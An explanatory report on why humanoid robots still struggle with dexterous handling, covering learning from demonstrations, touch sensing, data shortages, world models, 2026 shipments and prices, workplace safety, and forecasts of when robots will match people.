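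Robots can learn acrobatic movements in simulation, where a computer can repeat each one a huge number of times in seconds. Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the drawback the "blind gymnast" problem, because the robot is like a gymnast performing a practiced routine blindfolded. It does well until it meets an unexpected curb or a small child, and then it falls. Programmers can add random curbs to the simulation, but they have to think of each hazard first.

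A running track suits this training because so little on it changes. Brian Machado, the head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that "the floor doesn't do anything." A shirt, however, changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that handling objects depends on friction, tiny changes of shape and the exact points where surfaces touch. Simulations get these slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. A sprint record is therefore good evidence about a robot's motors and balance but very weak evidence about its hands.

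### How robots learn from demonstrations

Most recent progress with hands has come from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The operator may hold a second pair of robot arms, whose movements the robot copies, or wear a headset that tracks the operator's hands. A computer records what the cameras saw, where the robot's joints were and how the operator moved them. Operators typically repeat a task hundreds of times, taking 10 to 30 seconds each time.

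*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these models. Physical Intelligence built it from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that had already been trained on pictures and text, and added a network of 860 million parameters to produce movements. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds, along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". It produces 50 movement commands, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new set based on newer images.

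The movement network cannot simply learn the average of what people did. If half of the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would go straight into the cup. Ai and colleagues use a method called flow matching to avoid this. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement with random numbers, or noise:

mixture = t × recorded movement + (1 − t) × noise

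Here t is a number between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixture, the images and the instruction as input, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. When the robot is working, the network starts with pure noise and follows its predictions in five steps to reach a usable movement. Some starting noise leads to the path on the left and some to the path on the right, but very little leads into the cup.

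Starting with a model already trained on pictures and text greatly reduces the training a robot needs. The roboticist Benjie Holson points out in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that such a model can already identify a teapot and infer that someone might want to fill it with water. The model still has to be trained to lift the teapot.

Companies also want to use ordinary video of people at work, which is much cheaper than teleoperation. But video contains no motor commands, so software has to estimate how the person's hands moved in three dimensions and convert this into movements for a robot with different hands. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models got better at learning from human video as they grew.

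### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, Holson set roboticists 15 chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that he thought would require new techniques. Most would be easy for an eight-year-old. Holson demonstrated the chores himself. A robot had to do each one without human control, in a single unedited video, but it could use wheels and take up to ten times as long as he did.

Holson listed four weaknesses of robots at the time: they could not feel forces at the wrist, had little control of individual fingers, had no sense of touch, and could place things only to within 1 to 3 centimeters. Folding towels needs none of these abilities, so he chose tasks that seemed to need them.

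About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the tasks.

| Type of task | Done by Physical Intelligence | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Self-closing pull door | Round-knob push door; self-closing push door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt; turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window; make a peanut butter sandwich; use a key | |
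| Fingertips | Use a dog waste bag | Roll matched socks; peel an orange by hand |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter; wash a greasy pan; clean peanut butter off the gripper | |

Scientific American counts 11 because it includes the robot peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence does not count the orange because the robot used a metal tool, which broke the rules. Two other teams, IHMC Robotics and Sunday Robotics, completed the round-knob door and matched-socks tasks.

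The company reports that the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps or other measures of progress. They also needed a lot of data to learn such small jobs. Understanding AI reports that the company used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. On almost all the tasks, the robots took 4 to 10 times as long as a person.

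Earlier training on other robot tasks was essential. When the company gave the same demonstrations to a model previously trained only on pictures and text, the model never completed a task and made 9% progress on average. This agrees with the tests of language models connected to robot arms, in which general knowledge did not make up for a lack of physical practice.

Holson was surprised that the robots had done it without force sensors and with simple pincers instead of many-fingered hands. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting he was wrong to think spreading peanut butter needed force feedback. Cameras on the robot's wrists showed the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model could estimate the force from that.

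The demonstrations don't show how well the robots would do under other conditions. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He thinks each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data.

In January 2026, Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Some require speed, such as catching a thrown egg or hammering in a nail. Others are long or awkward, such as making a bed, putting on a duvet cover, or helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. In one, the robot must turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding. By early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Robots had solved the first set much faster than Holson expected, but the second set had already remained unsolved at least twice as long as most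 of the first.

### Rodney Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data, so collecting more of it will not give robots human dexterity. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

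Humanoid companies hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from huge collections of examples. Brooks argues that these networks owed more to human theories than it appears, because engineers had first put the data into a form that made learning possible. Speech systems usually cut sound into pieces about 25 milliseconds long and measure the strength of different pitches in each. Telephone engineers had developed much of this processing by finding out what listeners need to hear. Image networks used the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, a design that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on vision. Language models divide text into tokens and represent each token by a list of numbers that reflects how people use it.

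These methods also build on older ways of recording sound, pictures and language so that people elsewhere could hear, see or read them later. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch. We can't record what a hand feels while it ties a shoelace and play it back to another person.

People depend heavily on touch. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

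Brooks concludes that video alone can't teach dexterity, because it leaves out most of what a person's hand senses. He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose each action directly from what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The first step of this argument is weaker than Brooks suggests. Many newer image networks don't use the pattern detectors he describes, and some speech systems learn from raw sound. Preparing the data well clearly helps, but with enough examples a network can learn to do much of that preparation itself. It still can't recover information that the data never contained, so Brooks's point about touch doesn't depend on how image and speech systems developed.

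Physical Intelligence's results challenge Brooks's argument more directly. They came three months after he cited Holson's tasks as examples of what robots lacked, and they suggest that cameras capture more about force than he allowed for. A camera can often show a soft object bending, but it will not help much when a robot feels for keys in a pocket or when a hard object starts to slip without any visible change.

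The match experiment can also support either side. The woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, and a robot four times slower than a person would still meet Holson's time limit. But she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

Some developers are now adding touch. Brooks criticized the American company Figure for relying on video. In early 2026, Figure presented a new model called Helix 02, which uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms. Figure claims the model performed 61 actions in a row during a four-minute household task. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group built a device that holds a robot hand about 10 centimeters from a person's hand. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the person feels some of the force at the joints.

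Brooks comes close to premise 3, since he says engineers must understand what touch consists of before they can teach it to robots. But he mostly wants to know about nerve endings and how to record their signals, which requires much less than a circuit diagram of the brain.

### Mechanism, sensing and control

Hindustan Times says the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. Brooks says no humanlike robot hand has shown much dexterity in any general sense. Both can be right, because the article describes what a hand can physically do, while Brooks means what a robot can do with it.

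A robot hand's mechanism consists of its joints, motors and cables. Tesla's Optimus has a hand with 22 independent movements, but this alone does not guarantee skill. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot hand with the same number and found it so hard to control that he mostly used the robot's other hand, a two-fingered gripper. Brooks says jointed fingers have not been strong or durable enough for industrial work. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, which a joint bending once a second would reach in about 230 days of continuous use.

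Sensing is further behind. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands cannot match human ones for sensitivity. People can find a single grain of sand by touch and notice small differences in temperature. Holson says touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and much less advanced than cameras.

Control means choosing the right movements and forces. The basic method for controlling force is more than 40 years old, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026). Engineers program an arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to the place it is trying to reach:

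force = stiffness × distance from the target − damping × speed

To write on a whiteboard, the robot makes the imaginary spring soft toward the board, so that it doesn't crush the marker, and stiff along the surface, so that the letters come out straight. Agrawal told the magazine that robots trained by machine learning have not widely used force control. A person or a model also has to set the right stiffness for each new job.

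Teleoperation helps separate these problems. If a person can do a chore by operating the robot remotely, its mechanism and sensors are good enough for that chore, and the missing part is control. In 2024, Tesla's robots served drinks at a party, apparently with people operating them. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not.

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence go further and say that limited intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robots back, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. The pincers on their robots did much more than Holson expected, which supports their view. But training could not have fixed two problems the company reported. The gripper was too wide for the dress shirt's sleeve, so the robot could not hang the shirt up, and the robot could not peel the orange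 without a tool.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but that there is far too little of it now. He estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that companies use to train a large model.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Meta trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 130 million words a year:

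11 trillion words ÷ 130 million words a year ≈ 85,000 years

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of recordings. He notes that if robots gained one year of data per year, they would catch up in about 100,000 years. He also says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data.

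The gap looks smaller if companies can use large fleets. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would record about 3,300 years of data each year and reach 100,000 years in three decades. A hundred thousand robots would take three years. But someone has to pay for the robots and, until they can work alone, for their operators.

Internet video is plentiful. Goldberg puts YouTube's total at 35,000 years, which is probably far too low, since YouTube has said users upload more than 500 hours every minute, or about 30,000 years' worth annually. The main difficulty is quality, and Goldberg considers extracting precise hand movements from ordinary video a grand challenge that researchers will not solve in the foreseeable future.

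Companies have therefore found unusual ways to collect data. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, runs a 3,000-square-meter "data factory" where people teleoperate robots in rooms that include a mock convenience store. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors at work and offers customers a free three-hour cleaning by a cleaner who wears them. Tau Robotics sends a humanoid instead and charges $60 an hour.

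Goldberg prefers to let useful robots collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. To make such robots reliable enough to sell, Ambi combines machine learning with older engineering methods, such as calculating a safe path for the arm from its geometry. But sorting packages teaches a robot little about handling socks, so a company would have to move gradually from each job to a similar one.

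The 100,000 years measure how much text and image data exists, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs. Goldberg thinks robots may need even more, because physical skills are more complex than language. On the other hand, robot models start with what they have learned from text and pictures, and children manage with far less data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which is less than two years. A child inherits a great deal from evolution, but the comparison suggests that a better learning method could replace much of the missing data. If studying the brain revealed that method, neuroscience would help robots here too.

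### Generalization and world models

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is the company's best evidence that robots can do more than copy their lessons. It learned from many kinds of robot and from human video, and also from poor demonstrations and from failed attempts by earlier models. To keep it from imitating the failures, the company labeled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the instruction includes a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

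The system also includes a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will look. Given the instruction to open a refrigerator, the world model generates an image of what the cameras should see shortly afterward, including where the gripper should be. π0.7 then produces movements that lead toward that image. The company based the world model on a 14-billion-parameter image generator, so the world model can use knowledge from web pictures and videos that contain no robots.

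Other developers train robots in world models, which generate a kind of interactive video where a robot can practice. This may solve part of the blind gymnast problem because the scenes are as messy as real ones. But Hindustan Times notes that world models struggle with situations outside their training data. If that data has no examples of wet soap slipping, the model is unlikely to teach a robot how to hold it.

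Without extra training for each task, π0.7 roughly matched earlier models that the company had trained specifically to make espresso, fold laundry or build boxes. It followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms not in its training data. It also did better than earlier models when asked to reverse a usual routine, for example putting the trash in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash.

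Two other results are more surprising. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of arms that had never done laundry in training. The arms were longer and heavier than most in the training data, so the model had to use a different technique. It did as well as expert operators did when they first tried the task with the same arms. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on, when a person talked it through the steps.

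It is hard to know how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they generally can't measure how unfamiliar an instruction is because their training data are so broad. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports the team's reply that combining familiar pieces in new ways is what generalization means, and that the difference doesn't matter in practice. This is reasonable as long as every new chore consists of familiar pieces, but some chores, such as catching an egg, may not.

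The company also ran these tests itself, and all its robots had pincers. Still, π0.7 is evidence against the view that robots need hundreds of demonstrations for every chore. It has only about 5 billion parameters, small enough for a robot's onboard computer, so computing power does not seem to be its main limitation.

### How small errors add up

Useful housework consists of many steps, so a robot that is good at each step can still be bad at the whole job. If every step has the same chance of success and one failure ruins the job, LeCun's formula for errors in language models applies, with steps in place of tokens. At 99% per step, a robot finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. To finish 100 steps nine times out of ten, it needs about 99.9% per step. Physical Intelligence averaged 52% success on Holson's chores, which would imply about 94% per step if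 each chore had ten steps.

The result is again too pessimistic if the robot can correct its own mistakes. If it fails at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, it succeeds at 99.9% of steps and finishes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. How much this helps depends on the chore, because a robot can pick up a dropped sock but has to start over with a new egg if it drops one.

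The formula can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may cause others. A robot that grips a shirt slightly too far to the left may end up in a position that no operator demonstrated, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Physical Intelligence has operators take over and correct the robot in such cases, which gives the model examples of how to recover. The company says corrections alone are not enough for the best performance, because people can't always tell when to step in. Its robots therefore also practice and learn from the results.

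Long jobs also require memory. A robot making soup has to keep track of whether it has added the salt, because it can't tell by looking. According to Understanding AI, the company's recent models can retain information for up to 15 minutes by summarizing earlier events in text. That is long enough to fry an egg but not to assemble kitchen cabinets.

Some developers expect language models to plan the long jobs. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that once robots can reliably perform a series of skilled movements, AI will already be able to chain them into complex tasks. Theophile Gervet, the president of Genesis AI, similarly thinks robot companies should concentrate on jobs of five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. This is plausible given how well language models now plan, but it depends on robots performing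 the individual movements reliably. Planning may also be hard to separate from physical handling. Someone putting up a shelf may feel through the drill that the wall is hollow, and then has to change the plan.

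## Humanoid robots at work, and forecasts of when they will match people

In late 2026, customers use humanoids for much simpler work than the demonstrations suggest. They use most of the robots for performances, data collection or research, and the ones in industry mostly pick things up in one place and put them down in another.

### Shipments and prices

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of them. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use, which works out roughly as follows:

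| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance, for example in shops | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

More than 60% of the robots therefore went to the first two uses. Fewer than 4,000 went to factories and warehouses.

Other counts differ. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global's worldwide total of about 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts differ partly because some of AgiBot's robots have wheels instead of legs, and Unitree objects to calling those humanoids.

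The disagreement about uses matters more. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to only 37%. Adding entertainment brings the total to 70%, so the two firms may disagree only about whether entertainment, such as renting out dancing robots, is a commercial use. However, TechRepublic seems to treat performances as a separate category, and if so, the firms' figures conflict.

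Humanoid prices have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Part of the drop comes from a change in what people buy, because in 2024 Unitree introduced the G1, a much cheaper robot about the height of a child. But full-size robots have become cheaper too. Ludovic Righetti's laboratory at New York University has a humanoid that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent from a big Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000.

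### Agility's Digit

The best public information about a humanoid in industrial work comes from Agility Robotics, an American company that had to publish its accounts to list its shares on Nasdaq. The shares began trading on November 5, 2026.

Agility's robot, Digit, mainly moves totes, the plastic boxes warehouses use to carry goods. DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* reports that Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes at a site run by the logistics company GXO. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, puts Digits' total operating time at 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, about as many hours as 31 full-time employees work in a year.

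Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. More than half of the sales came from five robots bought by one of its investors. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $174,000, enough to pay for about three robots at the rate Agility plans to charge for its next model, Digit 5.

That rate is $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for an investment firm, compares it with the cost of hiring a warehouse worker, which he puts at $24 to $28 an hour including taxes, benefits or agency fees. The robot's hourly cost depends on how much the customer uses it:

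one shift, five days a week: $8,500 ÷ 173 hours ≈ $49 an hour

two shifts: $8,500 ÷ 347 hours ≈ $25 an hour

Sankar concludes that Digit matches the cost of a worker if it works about 330 hours a month. This assumes the robot works as fast as the person. If it were half as fast, it would need to work 660 of the 730 hours in a month.

Digit 5's battery would allow it to work almost around the clock. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* claims 90 minutes of work on a nine-minute charge, so the robot could run for almost 22 hours a day, compared with 16 for its predecessor. But few warehouses have work for it all night, and it would also need downtime for repairs.

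Agility also has to build the robots more cheaply. The materials for one Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 at first. The company hopes to cut this to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 a year and to $30,000 when it makes 10,000. Its orders, worth more than $300 million, would help. But GeekWire notes that they come from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots with an undisclosed customer, and depend on Agility reaching certain milestones. The customer receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service.

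Agility's plan is modest, even though the company has every reason to impress investors. It expects about 800 Digit 5 robots to be in use in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. By comparison, about 3 million people in the United States alone move freight and stock by hand.

### Safety around people

A factory can make an ordinary robot arm fairly safe by cutting its power when someone gets too close, because the arm stops in place. But a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person.

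Size makes this much worse. If a robot is twice as tall as another of the same shape and materials, it has eight times the mass, and its weight falls twice as far. The energy of the fall is:

energy = mass × 9.8 × height of the center of mass

When a 70-kilogram robot with its center of mass 0.9 meters above the floor falls over, it hits the ground with about 620 joules. A half-size copy would weigh just under 9 kilograms and hit with about 39 joules, a sixteenth as much. This is one reason why we can learn little about the safety of a full-size robot in a kitchen from a small one that dances safely among an audience. Brooks raises the same problem of scale and advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size humanoid when it is walking.

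Agility says Digit 5 will be able to work near people without physical barriers. Its sensors scan for people, and a separate safety controller makes the robot avoid them, stop or sit down. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) adds that if the robot can't interpret a safety situation, it is supposed to put down its load and squat. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk of falling, as long as the robot has time to squat. Customers have not yet tested this safety system at scale, and the first international safety standard for such robots is still being prepared.

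Safety also limits how strong a robot can be, because one strong enough for heavy labor can injure someone. This risk is harder to manage in a home than in a warehouse, since a toddler can't be trained to keep clear of the robot.

### Galbot, Figure and 1X

When Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI visited China in May 2026, he saw a robot from the Chinese company Galbot working in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took boxes off a shelf one at a time and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers. It took around 40 seconds per item, or about 90 items an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up.

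The American company Figure had its robots load sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina. In November 2025, it reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. The robots' forearms, which were packed with motors, wiring and cooling, broke most often. Figure has retired that model. It introduced the successor, Figure 03, in October 2025 and also wants to sell it to households.

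1X, a company founded in Norway, began taking orders for a household humanoid called Neo in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. If Neo can't do a chore on its own, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely through a headset. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch, a person controlled it throughout. Neo took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

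Teleoperation can be a sensible way to start, because it makes Neo useful before its software is ready and every session gives 1X training data. Hindustan Times points out that remote work may even be profitable in itself, as it is for companies that pay people in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets of delivery robots. But the customer has to let a stranger see into the house. A chore that a remote operator does through Neo is also still human labor, so it shouldn't count as progress toward a human-level robot unless the operator's share of the work shrinks.

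### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla started making its humanoid, Optimus, on a high-volume production line in Fremont, California, in the autumn of 2026. The line could eventually make a million robots a year. According to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, Tesla has not published a price or the number of robots it has made.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects to start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the team still has to improve the robot's AI, mechanics, reliability and service life. The hands remain the hardest part of the design. Musk said Tesla lacks training data for Optimus because it has no equivalent of the millions of cars that send it recordings of driving.

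Tesla's solution is an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practice tasks. If 20,000 robots practiced eight hours a day, they would record almost 7,000 years of experience annually. At that rate, closing Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap would take about 15 years, or less if robots learn more from their own practice than from the same amount of text and pictures.

### Forecasts of an early date

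Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, made the boldest forecast. In January 2026, he predicted that robots would have human-level abilities within the year, citing how fast the technology was moving. NVIDIA sells chips for training robot models and for the robots themselves, so it profits if other companies believe him and start building robots.

Musk's dates are mostly about production. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, he said that Tesla would be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Reports differ on his plans for Optimus in homes. Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026) reports that it could start working there in about a year, while 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that it will do dangerous and repetitive industrial jobs first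 and enter homes later, as production grows.

Musk has a great deal to gain from Optimus. He told the meeting that it could one day bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, and delivering a million robots is one of the goals in the pay package shareholders approved for him in 2025.

Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AgiBot, expects robots to have their "GPT-3.5" moment in three to five years (2029 to 2031). GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years*, explains that this means performing common, everyday tasks with a success rate of 80% to 90%. At that rate, a robot that did 500 small jobs a day would fail at 50 to 100 of them. Yao's forecast could therefore come true long before robots match people.

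His reason is that robot models should improve as language models did, with more data and more parameters. He has an interest in saying so, because AgiBot sells more humanoids than any other company and is considering a stock market listing. But the company has shown that robots can be very reliable at a narrow job. In a six-day livestream in June 2026, it reported a 99.99% success rate over 64,000 manufacturing tasks, or about six failures. Reaching that rate took a month of eight-hour sessions in the middle of the night. If every new job needs that much preparation, the robots will be much more useful in factories that repeat one job than in households.

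Alex Gajewski of Pantograph, who expects language models to handle planning, predicts a robot that can assemble others like itself in less than two years, by about late 2028. This could make robots much cheaper. But a factory can put every screw in the same place each time, so a robot that can assemble others there might still be unable to repair a kitchen tap in a home it has never seen.

Among these forecasters, only Huang explicitly promises human-level ability. Market forecasts are even less informative about what robots will be able to do. The research firm Omdia expects annual shipments to pass 1 million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026), but companies could reach that number by selling robots that only carry boxes.

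### Forecasts of a later date

Brooks writes that the idea of humanoids doing people's manual jobs just as well and more cheaply "any time within decades" is "pure fantasy thinking". In his January 2026 predictions, he said that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain pathetic compared with human hands beyond 2036. His main reason is the lack of data about touch, though his company's wheeled robots also compete with humanoids. He expects there to be plenty of machines called humanoids within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's robots.

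Yann LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. In his view, the robots' kung fu routines are rehearsed movements, and a useful robot would need a model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions. He, too, has a stake, since he founded a company to develop such models. His claim that no company knew how looks too strong now that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 uses a world model to do some chores it has not practiced. But his criticism still fits robots like Galbot's, which had to learn each new box.

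Lee, who interviewed many robotics experts for Understanding AI, concludes that it will take "many years — maybe even decades" to solve the remaining problems. This is one journalist's judgment, and he did not count the experts' answers. He also makes a good economic argument that a humanoid is worth its extra cost mainly if it can switch between jobs, which is what robots are worst at. Companies can now train a robot to do almost any single task with enough effort, but ordinary automation already does most of the tasks that justify the effort.

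Cost could delay the adoption of humanoid robots even after they work well. Chinese companies make the cheapest ones, but Black reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list. American customers may therefore have to wait for American prices to fall.

### Surveys and forecasting questions

Large surveys of AI researchers have covered physical work, though few respondents build robots. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

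But when the question was about occupations, the date moved to 2116. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people can do every job. The 69-year difference suggests that the researchers had no firm date in mind and that the wording strongly influenced their answers.

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the first general AI system includes a robot test. Among other things, the system must be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. In 2025, the forecasters' median date was in the early 2030s, which is much earlier than the dates in the surveys and would count as near-term. However, the robot does not need legs, a humanlike hand or the ability to work safely around children, so it could pass the test and still be far from a human-level humanoid.

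### How earlier forecasts turned out

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts. In 1999, Moravec predicted general-purpose robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He based these dates on the growth of computing power and on an estimate, scaled up from the retina, that matching a human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s, and they did. Jetson Thor performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations a second. But robots have fallen behind his schedule. The typical household robot of 2010 was a vacuum cleaner that bumped into the furniture, and he expected robots to learn their jobs from experience by 2020, which they are only starting to do now. His date for human-level robots is still 14 years away.

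Kurzweil, also writing in 1999, expected that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the human brain and reliable household robots would be everywhere. He was wrong about the robots. He was also wrong about the computer if the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as he estimated, because a $10,000 processor in 2020 reached only about 10¹⁴. He missed by a factor of 200 on that estimate, or by a factor of ten if Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ is right.

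Researchers have also been too optimistic about hands. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee within about six years. Ten years later, Physical Intelligence's robots could fold an inside-out T-shirt, but they were still much slower than a person at nearly all of Holson's chores. Researchers in the same survey expected a two-legged robot to beat the best human runners over 5 kilometers in about 12 years, or 2028. Given the sprint times in Beijing, that date may well be about right or even too late. The researchers seem to have overestimated how hard running is compared with folding, as Moravec's paradox would predict.

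Musk has set many targets for Optimus:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025, and high production for other companies in 2026 | In January 2026, Musk said Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus in any significant way; outside deliveries are now planned for late 2027 |
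| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025 | Probably fewer than 1,000 |
| Late 2025 | A public showing of the third version in early 2026 | Tesla had not shown it by late October |

The estimate for 2025 comes from two market counts. Omdia found that Tesla shipped a few hundred robots at most. Robotics and Automation News (2026), using Counterpoint's figures, gives Tesla nearly 5% of worldwide installations, which would be about 800 of 16,000. Halk TV's *Musk robot ordusu hazırlıyor* reported the early-2026 showing as a target, and iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* confirms that it had not happened when production began. Musk's robots tend to arrive, but a year or more late and in much smaller numbers than he predicts, so it would be reasonable to add a few years to his current dates.

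With 2026 almost over, Huang's forecast of human-level robots this year was right if it meant matching people at something physical, but clearly wrong if it meant doing what an ordinary adult can do. Robots did outrun the fastest person in history, but even in November leading language models could hardly get a simulated humanoid to load a dishwasher.

Skeptical forecasts have been wrong too. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast annual shipments of 38,000 in 2030. The industry passed 10,000 in 2025, two years early, and Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026. Omdia underestimated how many robots people would buy before the robots could do much. Robots also did most of Holson's first 15 chores months after Brooks cited them as examples of abilities robots lacked.

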